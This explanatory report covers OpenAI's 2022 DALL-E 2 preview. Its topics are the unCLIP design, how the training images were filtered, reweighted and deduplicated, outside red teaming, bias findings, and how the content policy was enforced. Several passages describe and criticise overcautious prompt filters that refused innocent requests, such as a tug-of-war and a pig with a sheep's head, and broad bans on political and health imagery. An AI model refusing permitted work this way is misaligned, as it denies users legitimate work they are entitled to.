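# OpenAI from April to June 2022: the DALL-E 2 preview and the work toward GPT-4

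## What DALL-E 2 was and how its training images were prepared

DALL-E 2 makes images from written descriptions. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco with close ties to Microsoft, announced it on April 6, 2022. A user typed a line such as "a corgi on a beach" and got back photo-quality pictures with plausible shadows and reflections. The user could then draw a box around part of a picture and describe a change to it. *Move over, Photoshop* (Kahn, 2022) reported that OpenAI considered the system a research project and was sharing it only with screened testers.

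OpenAI started in 2015 with $1 billion from Elon Musk and other Silicon Valley backers, and Microsoft added $1 billion in 2019, according to Quartz's *The best examples of DALL-E 2's strange, beautiful AI art*. The company was pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning a single program that equals or outdoes people across a wide range of tasks. But in April 2022 its only commercial product was access to GPT-3, a model that writes, summarises and translates text.

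Customers' programs sent text to GPT-3 through OpenAI's application programming interface (API) and got text back, without customers receiving the model itself. When OpenAI opened this service to a first group of customers in June 2020, it said that sales would help pay for research and that few organisations could afford to run such a large model. OpenAI could also cut off customers who misused the service, which a developer cannot do after publishing a model. ITPro, in *OpenAI launches language tool once deemed ‘too dangerous to make public’*, called the launch a break with the non-profit principles on which OpenAI was founded. By March 2021 more than 300 apps were using GPT-3 to produce 4.5 billion words a day, and later that year OpenAI dropped the waiting list, as VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*.

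In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI wrote that while selling GPT-3, it had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing the model, some for purposes it had not expected to be common, such as spam for dubious medical products. It also admitted that it had filtered toxic text out of GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it had thought of the model as an internal research artifact. The post came out a month before DALL-E 2, for which OpenAI cleaned the data before training.

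The first DALL-E, from January 2021, was a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that handled images as if they were text. OpenAI explained in *DALL·E* (2021) that it divided each image into a 32 by 32 grid of coded patches, put the 1,024 codes after the caption, and trained the model to predict them one at a time. The resulting images tended to be cartoonish, and the model coloured the wrong objects more often when captions named more of them.

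### From caption to image

For DALL-E 2, OpenAI dropped the one-code-at-a-time method and combined two newer techniques. One is CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model that turns an image or a caption into a list of numbers called an embedding. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Training moves an image's embedding closer to that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The resulting embedding records roughly what a picture shows and its style, but leaves out most of the detail.

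The other technique is diffusion. Training mixes a clean image x with random noise ε to get √a·x + √(1−a)·ε, where a runs from 1 (the untouched image) down to 0 (pure static). A network receives the mixture and learns to predict the noise by minimizing the squared difference between its prediction and ε. To make a new picture, the network starts from static and removes a little predicted noise at a time. OpenAI had already built a text-to-image system this way in December 2021, described in *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021). Many text-to-image systems have since used diffusion, though Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, traces a shift from denoising pixels to denoising a compressed code.

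Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, put the two together and named the method unCLIP, because it runs CLIP's image encoder backwards. They wrote it as a product of two probabilities:

P(x|y) = P(x|z,y) P(z|y)

Here x is an image, y is its caption, and z is the image's CLIP embedding. P(x|y) is the probability of an image given a caption, which a text-to-image system has to model. P(z|y) is the "prior", a model that produces an image embedding from a caption. P(x|z,y) is the "decoder", a diffusion model that generates an image from the embedding and, optionally, the caption. The equation holds because each image has exactly one CLIP embedding, so x determines z and P(x|y) equals P(x,z|y), which the chain rule of probability factors into the decoder and the prior. To generate an image, the system samples z first and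 then x.

Ramesh and colleagues tested whether the system needed a prior, since CLIP also makes embeddings of captions and the decoder could use those directly. They scored each variant by FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images lie from those of real ones, so lower is better. Among systems of the same small scale, the one with a prior scored best, at 7.99. A decoder trained on caption embeddings scored 9.16, and one trained on image embeddings but given caption embeddings scored 16.55.

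The decoder produces an image of only 64 by 64 pixels. A second diffusion model enlarges it to 256 by 256, and a third to 1,024 by 1,024, four times the first DALL-E's resolution along each side. Neither of these two models receives the caption, because Ramesh and colleagues found that it didn't help. The first image therefore has to contain everything that depends on the caption's meaning, and they suspected this was why busy scenes had too little detail.

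For the version of DALL-E 2 that testers used, OpenAI trained models similar in size to those in the paper, but for longer, with a modified architecture, and on a larger dataset that it had filtered for aesthetic quality and safety.

### What evaluators and early users found

OpenAI asked people to compare 1,000 images from DALL-E 2 with 1,000 from its predecessor, according to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s DALL·E 2 can churn out hi-res conceptual art from text commands*. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page reports that the evaluators preferred DALL-E 2 for caption matching 71.7% of the time and for photorealism 88.8% of the time.

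Most of that gain was already present in GLIDE. Nichol and colleagues reported that human judges preferred GLIDE to the first DALL-E 87% of the time for photorealism and 69% of the time for matching the caption. When Ramesh and colleagues compared unCLIP directly with GLIDE, evaluators preferred unCLIP 48.9% of the time for photorealism, a tie within the margin of error, and 45.3% of the time for caption matching, a small loss. unCLIP clearly won on variety. Evaluators who saw two grids of pictures made from the same captions judged unCLIP's more diverse 70.5% of the time.

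Guidance is a setting that exaggerates the caption's influence on each denoising step. Turning it up makes pictures look better but more alike. In GLIDE, the camera angle, colour and size of objects converged as guidance rose. In unCLIP, the embedding fixed those things before the decoder began, so guidance could improve the lighting without making the scenes more alike.

The same CLIP embedding caused other problems. unCLIP mixed up the colours more often than GLIDE did when asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube, and it rendered written words badly. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that a CLIP embedding does not tie each property to its object, so it may encode red, blue and two cubes without encoding which cube is which colour.

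In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, outside researchers Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) tested the system on fourteen deliberately hard captions, looking at ten images for each. Five captions produced at least one fully correct image, but none produced ten. Only one of ten images correctly showed an elephant behind a tree, with its trunk visible on one side and its back legs on the other. None of the images for "An old man is talking to his parents" showed a pair of even older people. For an oil painting of a couple caught in the rain without umbrellas, half the images included umbrellas. The system got some things right that the researchers had expected it to miss, such as a maple tree bare of leaves in a New England January. It refused one caption about a donkey and an octopus playing tug-of-war, probably because OpenAI's content policy filter detected the word "war".

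Marcus and colleagues used fourteen captions chosen to be difficult, so their results cannot give a failure rate for ordinary use, and they did not offer one. They argued that the right measure depends on the purpose. Nine failures in ten are acceptable to an illustrator who can pick the best image, but not in a safety-critical application. Swimmer963 (2022), in *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, reached a similar view from an illustrator's perspective after probably dozens of hours with the system. Given a bare list of eight objects, DALL-E 2 consistently drew at least seven, sensibly arranged in a room. When a scene had two distinct characters, it assigned their hair, age and clothing more or less at random. The only word it could reliably spell was "STOP", on a stop sign.

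People disagreed about how deep the fault went. In a long comment under Swimmer963's post, one reader blamed the small text encoder in CLIP. Its training seldom included two pictures of the same objects in different arrangements, the commenter argued, and so did little to teach it the difference. The commenter thought a bigger language model in its place would fix most of the trouble. In May 2022 Google announced Imagen, which used a much larger text encoder and could put legible words into its pictures. Marcus was not persuaded, and explained why in *Horse rides astronaut*. Imagen drew an astronaut riding a horse well, but the published attempts at a horse riding an astronaut all failed until a Google scientist reworded the request. Marcus took this as evidence that the system could draw the scene but had failed to connect the sentence with it, though he had no access to Imagen and was working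 from a handful of published examples. Both he and the commenter blamed the handling of language rather than the drawing. The commenter turned out to be right about spelling, at least, since later and larger systems write legible text.

### Filtering out violence and sex

DALL-E 2 was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. In late June 2022 OpenAI described how it had prepared them. It began by removing images of graphic violence and sexual content. A model trained without such images has difficulty producing them, whether or not a user asks for them.

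No one can check hundreds of millions of images by hand, so OpenAI trained classifiers to do it. Staff wrote a specification of each category and collected a few hundred examples that fitted it and a few hundred that did not. OpenAI then improved the classifiers with two more sets of labelled images. To reduce false alarms, people labelled images that the current classifier had flagged at a setting so sensitive that most of them were harmless. To find harmful images that the classifier missed, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions on different splits of the labelled data, noted which known harmful images they tended to miss, and searched the unlabelled collection for similar-looking images, which people then labelled.

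For the final run, OpenAI set the classifiers to catch nearly all the bad images and accepted that they would also remove many acceptable ones. It argued that a developer can add missing images later with further training, but making a model forget something it has learned is much harder. The classifiers removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not break the content policy.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with identical settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. When asked for explicit or graphic material, the model trained on filtered data generally produced less of it. OpenAI gave no rates for this comparison, which did not test DALL-E 2 itself. The filters covered only explicit and graphic material. A racist caricature without gore or nudity would pass, so OpenAI had to rely on its rules and checks for users to deal with such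 images.

In the comparison, the model trained on unfiltered data drew more men than women for the prompt "a ceo", while the model trained on filtered data drew almost only men. OpenAI had not expected this difference.

### Reweighting the images that remained

OpenAI had two guesses about the cause. The internet may show women in sexualised settings more often than men, so that even a fair filter would remove more images of women, and the classifiers themselves may have been biased. To measure the effect, OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after filtering. "Woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less. If the 5% figure describes the same filter, it removed about 5% of all images but at least 14% of those with "woman" in the caption.

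OpenAI corrected for this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. It illustrated the method with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, twice as many cats as dogs remain, and a model trained on those images will draw too many cats. Doubling each remaining dog image's contribution to the training error restores the balance, as if each one appeared twice.

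With real data nobody can list every category that a filter has thinned out. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier, which looked at an image and estimated whether it came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, starting from even odds. Each image in the filtered set then received the weight

P(unfiltered|image) / P(filtered|image)

If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 for "unfiltered", the weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4, which means images of that kind are four times as common in the unfiltered data. The formula also reproduces the toy example. Dogs make up half of the original set and a third of the filtered one, so their weight is 1.5. Cats get a weight of 0.75, and the ratio between the two weights is again two.

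OpenAI kept this classifier weak on purpose. A very accurate one would learn the filter's own rule and give every image that had passed the filter the same weight, which would change nothing. A weaker one detects broad kinds of image that the filter has made scarce.

After further training with the weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples where OpenAI had noticed bias. The word counts also improved, though the post is inconsistent about which figures belong to which word. It first gives the losses as 14% for "woman" and 6% for "man". Later it lists the words as "man" and "woman", with old losses of 14% and 6% and new ones of 1% and –1%, in that order. It is therefore unclear which word ended 1% down and which 1% up, but either way the gap between them shrank from eight percentage points to two.

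That is good evidence that reweighting undid much of the filter's damage, though it comes from only a handful of hand-picked words. It does not show that DALL-E 2 was unbiased, and OpenAI did not claim that it did. Reweighting aimed to match the unfiltered dataset, and a model trained on that dataset already drew mostly men for "a ceo". Outside testers also reported this kind of bias in the preview. Reweighting made the remaining pictures of women count for more in training, but it could not restore the ones the filter had removed.

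### Removing near-duplicates

OpenAI's last measure dealt with the copying of training images, which earlier in-house models had sometimes reproduced exactly. This raises copyright questions and, if the picture shows a real person, privacy questions. OpenAI took 50,000 captions from the training data, generated an image for each, ranked the results by similarity to the original and inspected the closest by hand. A few hundred, fewer than 1%, were true copies. Almost all were simple graphics, and every one had near-duplicates in the training data, such as drawings of the same clock showing one, two and three o'clock.

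The obvious fix was to keep one image from each group of near-duplicates. Comparing every image with every other would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons, so OpenAI sorted the images into 1,024 clusters of similar images and compared only within clusters. If the clusters are about equal in size, this cuts the work roughly a thousandfold. On a sample of the data, this method found 85% of the duplicate pairs and missed those split between clusters. Because the cluster boundaries change each time the images are clustered, OpenAI repeated the clustering to get five versions and searched within the clusters of each, which found 97%. If the misses had been independent from one clustering to the next, five rounds at 85% would have missed fewer than one pair in 10,000, so some pairs must be consistently hard to place in the same cluster.

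Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset. OpenAI worried that this would make the model worse, because it might need many similar pictures of clocks to learn how clocks tell the time. It trained two otherwise identical models, one with the duplicates and one without, and human evaluators slightly preferred the model trained without them. OpenAI then repeated the 50,000-caption test on a model trained on the deduplicated data and found no copies of training images, even when it compared each generated picture with the entire training set.

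Zero in 50,000 is a strong result for ordinary use, but by the usual statistical rule it still allows a true rate as high as about six in 100,000. The test also did not target the worst cases. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) did so for Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They picked the 350,000 most-duplicated images in its training data and generated 500 pictures from each caption, 175 million in all. When at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they suspected a memorised image and compared it with the original. They recovered more than a hundred near-exact copies from Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen together, including photographs of identifiable people and company logos. In separate experiments on small models, diffusion models leaked more than twice as much training data as GANs, the older type of image generator.

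These results support OpenAI's explanation, since duplicated pictures are far more likely to be memorised than others. They do not show whether removing lookalike images stopped DALL-E 2 from reproducing its training pictures, because Nasr and colleagues did not attack that model. An outsider could hardly have done so in the same way, because OpenAI had not released the training images against which to check a suspected copy. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) summarises later work which found that the captions used in training also strongly affect whether a model reproduces a picture. Removing lookalike images does not address that cause.

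## Testing by outside researchers and the published account of risks

OpenAI's own staff did the filtering, reweighting and deduplication. In February 2022, the company invited 23 outside researchers to "red team" DALL-E 2, that is, to find as many flaws as they could so that OpenAI could improve it, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). OpenAI publicly announced the system no more than about nine weeks later.

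Lama Ahmad of OpenAI told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that the company had worked with researchers from universities and civil society organisations who had already thought hard about harms including disinformation, bias, violent content and harmful images of children. The researchers helped OpenAI develop its safeguards. They also advised on the release, and one of their main suggestions was to begin with trusted users only.

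With GPT-3, OpenAI sold access to vetted companies while scholars were still testing the model for bias, including its tendency to link Muslims with violence. In 2021 a Vox reporter asked Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, whether that made sense. Agarwal replied that sales and bias research had so far run in parallel and that "maybe that should change for future models". With DALL-E 2, outside testing at least began before the preview, and OpenAI allowed no commercial use.

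### What the Risks and Limitations document covered

OpenAI published its findings alongside the preview in a document on the code-sharing site GitHub. It sorted the risks into six categories, which the newsletter Year 2049 summarised soon after the launch: explicit content; bias and representation; harassment, bullying and exploitation; disinformation and misinformation; economic effects; and copyright and trademarks.

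DALL-E 2's filters blocked prompts that they identified as violent, sexual or political. Because they checked the wording of the prompt rather than the picture, some harmlessly worded prompts got through and produced pictures that suggested violence or nudity. The filters also blocked innocent prompts, such as one about a tug-of-war, apparently because it contained the word "war". Making a word filter stricter stops more harmful prompts but also more innocent ones. In July OpenAI said that it had made its filters more accurate at blocking violations while still leaving room for creative work, but it published no rate for either kind of error.

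The worry about harassment came largely from the editing tool. When DALL-E 2 changes part of a picture, it matches the surrounding texture, shadows and reflections. OpenAI used it to give the Mona Lisa a mohawk, and the light fell on the new hair from the correct side. Someone could use the same tool on a photograph of a classmate or former partner to make a humiliating image that looks real. People could already do this in Photoshop, but it took longer and they had to learn how. OpenAI said it used "advanced techniques" to stop the system from producing photorealistic faces of real people, though Year 2049's writer could find no explanation of how they worked. During the preview, OpenAI also began rejecting uploaded images with realistic faces in them.

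BigDATAwire (2022) quoted OpenAI's description of two disinformation dangers. People could use such models to make deceptive pictures, and the models could also change "how people perceive the authenticity of content more generally". The second danger remains even if nobody misuses DALL-E 2, because people who know that convincing fakes exist may start to doubt genuine photographs. OpenAI's measures dealt with the first danger. It refused political prompts and blocked attempts to create the likeness of celebrities and prominent politicians. These measures protect named politicians better than they protect the public from fake pictures of anonymous people in an invented disaster.

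The economic risk was that DALL-E 2 could take over some of the work of designers, photographers, models and artists. OpenAI barred commercial use during the preview, but Year 2049's writer doubted that anyone could track where the images went. Even if enforced, the ban could only delay the effect until OpenAI allowed commercial use.

The system could also draw trademarked logos and copyrighted characters. Removing near-duplicates from the training data did little to prevent this, because DALL-E 2 could learn a famous cartoon character from many different images and draw it without copying any one of them. Such images are scattered through an enormous dataset and are hard to filter out.

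OpenAI also acknowledged in the document that a harmless preview might still lead others to invest more in the same technology.

### The evidence of bias

The document contained OpenAI's own examples of bias. DALL-E 2 drew men when asked for a lawyer and women when asked for a flight attendant. It drew nurses mostly as women and CEOs mostly as men, and it showed white people too often in general. It also made weddings, restaurants and homes look Western unless the user asked for something else. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, later listed the document among the reports in its entry on DALL-E 2's biased pictures.

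Some testers found a different pattern with unflattering prompts. One told Wired that all eight attempts with prompts such as "a photo of an angry man" had produced men of colour.

Eight trials are enough to show that something was wrong with DALL-E 2's responses to those prompts. If it had drawn men of colour half the time, it would have produced eight in a row in only one of every 256 sets of eight, on average. By the usual 95% standard, the result rules out any rate below about 69%. The true rate could still have been below 100%, because a system that drew men of colour 85% of the time would produce eight in a row more than a quarter of the time.

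The choice of prompts is a bigger problem than their small number. Red-team members look for faults and tend to report the prompts that exposed one, so the eight are not a sample of what ordinary users type. The tester also reported no comparison set, such as the same number of attempts at "a photo of a happy man", which would help show whether the word "angry" made the difference. OpenAI's finding that the system drew too many white people in general is a rough substitute, and it makes the tester's result look more troubling.

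Luccioni, Akiki, Mitchell and Jernite later analysed a larger set of images from DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. They found that DALL-E 2 produced white men 97% of the time for prompts like "CEO" or "director", according to *See how biased AI image models are*, a digest of MIT Technology Review's coverage.

### The advice OpenAI took, and the advice it did not

OpenAI followed the suggestion to start with trusted users. At first only about 400 people had access, including its employees and board members, and academics and artists that it had picked. Miles Brundage, its head of policy research, told Vox that a small group of real users would reveal problems that nobody could foresee, which made it "valuable to get in contact with reality". He also said that some of OpenAI's researchers wanted to release the system because they could see others catching up.

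Several testers wanted OpenAI to go further and release a version that could not make faces at all. They had a good case, because harassment and political fakery mostly need a believable person in the picture, and viewers judge race and gender largely from the face. Year 2049's writer similarly proposed training the system only on styles such as line drawing, cartoon and watercolour, so that nobody would mistake its pictures for photographs. Either restriction would have worked even when a filter failed, because the model itself would have been unable to make faces or realistic photographs.

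Removing faces would have ruled out every harmless portrait and, in the first version, most illustrations with people in them. OpenAI instead kept faces, tried to block the likenesses of real people, and asked users not to share photorealistic faces. Brundage's argument for learning from use also supports keeping faces, since a system that could not draw them would have taught OpenAI little about how people use or misuse them. But that argument is weaker for bias than for unforeseen problems, because OpenAI already knew about the bias. Vox doubted that learning more about it was a good enough reason to launch, even to a few hundred people.

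Helen Ngo, a researcher affiliated with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, raised the more basic problem that the field had no standard way to measure bias. Some researchers had studied how strongly models link certain attributes with certain groups, but Ngo called the subject "super understudied". Without an agreed measure, a developer cannot say how biased its system is, whether a new version is less biased, or what level would be low enough for release.

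Brundage did not dispute this. He said nobody had a foolproof answer to bias, so much of the work for now lay in "just being transparent and upfront with users about the remaining limitations". OpenAI had done some of that by publishing unflattering pictures from its own system. Users can learn from these that a prompt for a lawyer will probably produce a man, but this does little for people who see the finished picture elsewhere and have never heard of the document. OpenAI was much less open about its next step against bias.

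### The July change

In July 2022 OpenAI announced a new technique to make DALL-E 2's pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". It applied to prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". Early users had reported biased images, which helped OpenAI design and assess the technique. In an internal evaluation, users were "12x more likely" to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it.

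OpenAI did not publish the two rates behind that ratio. If "12x" compares the shares of users who said yes, the share before the change was at most about 8%, since twelve times anything higher would exceed 100%. The share afterwards could be anywhere from a few per cent to nearly 100%. The question also differed from the stated aim, because a user can agree that a set of pictures looks diverse even when its mix of people is nothing like the world's population.

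The announcement said only that the technique worked "at the system level". New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reported that users soon found evidence that the system was adding words to their prompts. Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for a person holding a sign "that says" and ended the prompt there. DALL-E 2 drew a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". A similar prompt for pixel art produced a woman whose sign read "FEMALE". Words added to the end of these prompts would appear as the sign's text. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, noted that DALL-E 2 rarely produced legible words that were not in the prompt, which made coincidence unlikely.

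An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the system added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, choosing them with weights based on the world's population. OpenAI refused to give New Scientist access to run its own tests. The Daily Beast ran the sign prompts again that September.

Reweighting the training images was meant to restore the proportions of the unfiltered internet data. The July change aimed instead to match the world's population, so half the CEOs should be women even though far fewer than half of real CEOs are. Choosing between those targets requires a judgement about what a picture of "a CEO" is for, which no measure of bias can settle. Adding words also left the model itself unchanged. It could vary the people at a wedding, for instance, without making the wedding any less Western.

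Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the change "a sticking plaster" that made the system seem less biased without changing the culture behind the training data. The Daily Beast made much the same complaint about the data. Offert and Phan (2022) went further, calling OpenAI's attempts to remove bias a failure and arguing that systems like DALL-E 2 keep reproducing whiteness as a hidden default. The 97% figure for "CEO" and "director" seems to support them, since OpenAI had named "CEO" as a prompt that the change covered. The change acted on the prompt, so anyone who used the model without that step would still have seen the old bias.

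Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute objected to the secrecy, which left the public guessing what OpenAI had done and unable to judge whether there was a better way. This was the easiest criticism to address, because OpenAI could have explained the added words in a sentence when it announced the change. A user who asked for a firefighter would then have known why the picture showed the person it did.

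### How system cards developed

The Risks and Limitations document is also known as DALL-E 2's system card, and OpenAI published system cards for later image generators too. In October 2023, it disclosed in the *DALL·E 3 System Card* that the new system rewrote users' prompts. The card also included measured tests and drew on another round of outside red teaming, which built on the work done for DALL-E 2.

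Testing later became more formal. For its Red Teaming Network, OpenAI paid outside experts for their time and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. It has published many of their findings in system cards, but the agreements let the company largely decide what the public learns. The public heard about the eight angry men and the advice on faces because DALL-E 2's testers talked to a reporter.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) explains how a developer can turn testers' observations into automated evaluations. If testers find requests that a model should refuse, the developer can run those requests on each new version and count the refusals. An automated test could have run the "angry man" prompts and a neutral comparison through DALL-E 2 thousands of times. The paper also suggests that developers disclose which versions of a model the testers saw,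 since a finding about an early version may not hold for the released one.

When OpenAI (2025) added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, it wrote only an addendum to an existing card that concentrated on the added risks. The new system could transform uploaded images and reliably put text into pictures, and OpenAI said that its safeguards drew on lessons from DALL-E and its video generator, Sora. An addendum is quicker to read than a full card, but readers need the older documents for the other risks.

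OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes checks at three points. One set of classifiers examines the written request before the system makes anything, another examines any images the user has uploaded, and the system analyses the finished picture before the user sees it. The last check can catch a harmful picture made from a harmless-looking prompt, a gap OpenAI had reported in 2022. This check matters more now because the new system's "thinking mode" can search the web and expand a basic prompt into a far more detailed one, so the user's words give less indication of what the picture will show.

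## Admitting users and enforcing the content policy

OpenAI followed the red team's advice to begin with trusted users and limited access to 400 people, most of whom already had ties to the company. About 200 were employees and 165 were "company friends" (board members, a few Microsoft employees, and friends and family of staff), according to Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public*. Ten were artists or other creative professionals, which left about 25 places for researchers.

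OpenAI conceded that this way of giving access was not inclusive and might favour certain groups, but thought it right overall for a first stage. With so few users, staff could still review the pictures and study misuse. On May 18, Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that users had made over 3 million images, or roughly 71,000 a day. At one picture a second, a person would need about 20 hours to look through a day's output, so two or three reviewers could manage it. By late September users were making 2 million images a day, which would have taken about seventy reviewers.

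From May 18 OpenAI admitted up to 1,000 people a week from its waitlist. The preview ended on July 20, when it opened a beta and began inviting a million more, as it announced in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022). At the pace set in May, the nine weeks in between would have added about 9,000 users, so the beta was to increase their number about a hundredfold. (A timeline in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) puts the preview, the weekly admissions and the beta each a month too early.)

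### What non-commercial use meant

During the preview, users could make pictures and show them to others, but could not sell them or use them in a business. "This is not a product," Mira Murati, OpenAI's head of research, told The New York Times (*Meet DALL-E, the A.I. That Draws Anything at Your Command*, 2022). OpenAI planned to offer the system to graphic artists eventually, but wanted to find its faults first.

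But users told OpenAI they wanted to illustrate children's books and newsletters, design characters for games and draw storyboards for films. The ban had at least one apparent exception. In June someone used DALL-E 2 to make a magazine cover, which Tech Brew's *DALL-E 2 now has a million spots up for grabs* (2022) called the first generated by AI. OpenAI presumably gave permission, since it later cited magazine covers as a good use of the system.

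With the beta, OpenAI dropped the ban on commercial use, even for pictures users had made during the preview. It also began charging for images beyond a free allowance. Users got 50 free credits in their first month and 15 in each later month, and could buy 115 more for $15. One credit covered four images from a new prompt or three from an edit.

OpenAI's terms still gave it ownership of every image. Users had exclusive rights to use the images they made, but would lose those rights if they broke the content policy. Grimm (2026), in *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony*, doubted that OpenAI could have enforced this. AI-generated images cannot be copyrighted in the United States, so OpenAI could not have sent the usual takedown notices and would have had to sue for breach of contract. OpenAI gave up its claim to ownership in November 2022.

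### The content policy and its critics

The policy first banned making, uploading or sharing images that were "not G-rated or that could cause harm" (G is the American film rating for all ages). It then listed eleven forbidden subjects: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sex, shocking material such as bodily fluids, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. rendo1 and luc (2022) copied the list for other users in *DALL·E 2 Prompt Engineering Guide*.

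The ban on violence also covered the suffering or humiliation of others. Grimm got access in late July and asked for "The crucified pope, painting by Francis Bacon", which combined two of Bacon's best-known themes. DALL-E 2 returned a warning. Crucifixions are among the most common subjects in European painting, so a G-rated standard excludes many works that museums show to children. But if OpenAI had allowed gore in paintings, anyone could have gotten it by adding "painting by" to the prompt.

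The bans on politics and health were broader still. OpenAI forbade pictures of politicians, ballot boxes and protests, and of the "treatment, prevention, diagnosis, or transmission of diseases". As worded, the bans covered even posters reminding people to vote or wash their hands. Grimm called it preposterous to treat political and health images as mostly harmful, argued that banning them ran against the public interest in a democracy, and suspected that OpenAI was mainly protecting its reputation.

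A blanket ban on political content still had some merit. OpenAI could not tell from a prompt whether a picture of a protest would end up in a school essay or a smear campaign, and the ban meant it did not have to decide case by case which side had gone too far. The ban did little harm when there were only a few hundred testers, but the argument for it got weaker when OpenAI kept it for a beta meant for a million people.

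To protect real people, OpenAI also barred users from uploading pictures of anyone to alter, and asked them not to share photorealistic images that included faces. Jang described the request as a way to limit harm while OpenAI worked on the system's biases, and believed it had worked.

The rule against sharing realistic faces inconvenienced honest users. Swimmer963, in *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, complained that the system kept adding realistic faces to scenes unasked, which made those images unshareable. The rule also hindered research. When Marcus and colleagues tested the caption about a couple in evening wear caught in the rain, the system first produced photographs, six of which unquestionably fitted the caption. The researchers could not publish photographs of people who might be recognisable, so they ran the caption again as an oil painting and printed those images instead.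 The rule must also have made it harder for outsiders to document the biases Jang mentioned, since they could not post a photograph of eight angry men as evidence.

OpenAI lifted the restriction in the week of June 21. In *New DALL-E content sharing policy*, it justified the change with two new safeguards. DALL-E 2 would reject uploads containing realistic faces, and it would refuse to imitate any public figure, not only prominent politicians as before. Testers had been generating faces for weeks and could now publish them, though The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022) described the change as permission to generate them. One tester, Patrick Clair, was delighted and promised a feed of "people that never existed".

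One user on OpenAI's forum asked whether the new rule covered Napoleon, Elvis, King Tut and the Mona Lisa. Another thought it safest if the system could not imitate any particular person, living or dead, because exceptions for historical figures would be hard to police. A third replied that pictures of people have many harmless uses and that abuse depends on intent and context. Neither safeguard covered invented people, such as The Decoder's example of fictional children in a war zone. OpenAI would probably have treated such a picture as deception if it had noticed it.

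OpenAI put a watermark in the corner of every image and required users to disclose that the images they shared were AI-generated. These measures were a simple way to inform viewers, but anyone who meant to deceive could crop out the watermark, and the disclosure rule did not bind people who copied an image from the original user.

### From a refused prompt to a closed account

A filter checked each prompt before DALL-E 2 generated an image, and if it detected a problem, the user got a warning instead of a picture. In a demonstration for The New York Times, it blocked "a pig with the head of a sheep". OpenAI said the combination of "pig" and "head" had most likely tripped a filter against bullying. In an undated help page, *I received a warning while using DALL·E 2. Will I be banned?*, OpenAI wrote that it had built the filter "to err on the side of caution".

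Grimm's experiments suggested that a language model judged the whole prompt, although many users assumed that the filter was a list of forbidden words. The warning Grimm received did not name the rule. It said only that the request "may not follow our content policy" and that further violations could lead to automatic suspension. A writer for Mozilla Foundation's *Computer Says No* who had asked for DALL-E 2's feelings about environmental degradation also had to guess which rule the request may have broken.

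Developers have a reason to be vague about refusals, because every detail also helps people trying to get around the filter, but OpenAI could have named the category without revealing what triggered the refusal. Twitter named the category when it removed one of Grimm's posts in 2021, and Grimm, who disliked almost everything else about Twitter's procedure, found the rule easily.

In addition to the prompt filter, OpenAI ran an automatic system for detecting and responding to violations, and it asked users to report suspicious images. Human reviewers then examined flagged images, and Jang wrote that OpenAI deactivated an account after confirming a violation. According to the help page, however, the system suspended accounts automatically, and a person reviewed the decision afterwards and restored access if the suspension was unjustified. Both descriptions may be true, for different kinds of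 violation or at different dates. Suspending first stops a determined abuser sooner, but it locks out an innocent user until someone reviews the case. Grimm gathered from Reddit posts that tens of warnings in as many minutes would reliably get an account closed, so a user who systematically tested the limits would probably lose access.

### What the figures of May 18 measured

Jang reported that less than 0.05% of downloaded or publicly shared images had been flagged as possible violations, and that reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags. That means fewer than 50 of every 100,000 such images were flagged, and at most about 15 were confirmed as violations.

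The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 is pretty compliant* applied these percentages to all 3 million images and arrived at 450 violations, but the percentages cover only images that users downloaded or shared. DALL-E 2 made ten pictures for each prompt at the time, and people tend to keep the best. If users kept one in ten, the base was 300,000 images and there were at most 45 confirmed violations. OpenAI did not publish the number of downloaded or shared images, so nobody outside the company can work out the true count.

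The larger gap in the figures is the violations that nobody flagged. The 30% is the share of flags that were correct, so it doesn't show how many violations were missed. If flags caught half of all violations, the real rate was up to 30 in 100,000, and if they caught a tenth, it was up to 150. To find out, OpenAI would have had to check a random sample of unflagged images, and Jang didn't mention doing so. The figures also exclude pictures that users viewed but never saved and prompts that the filter refused, so they don't show how often people tried to break the policy.

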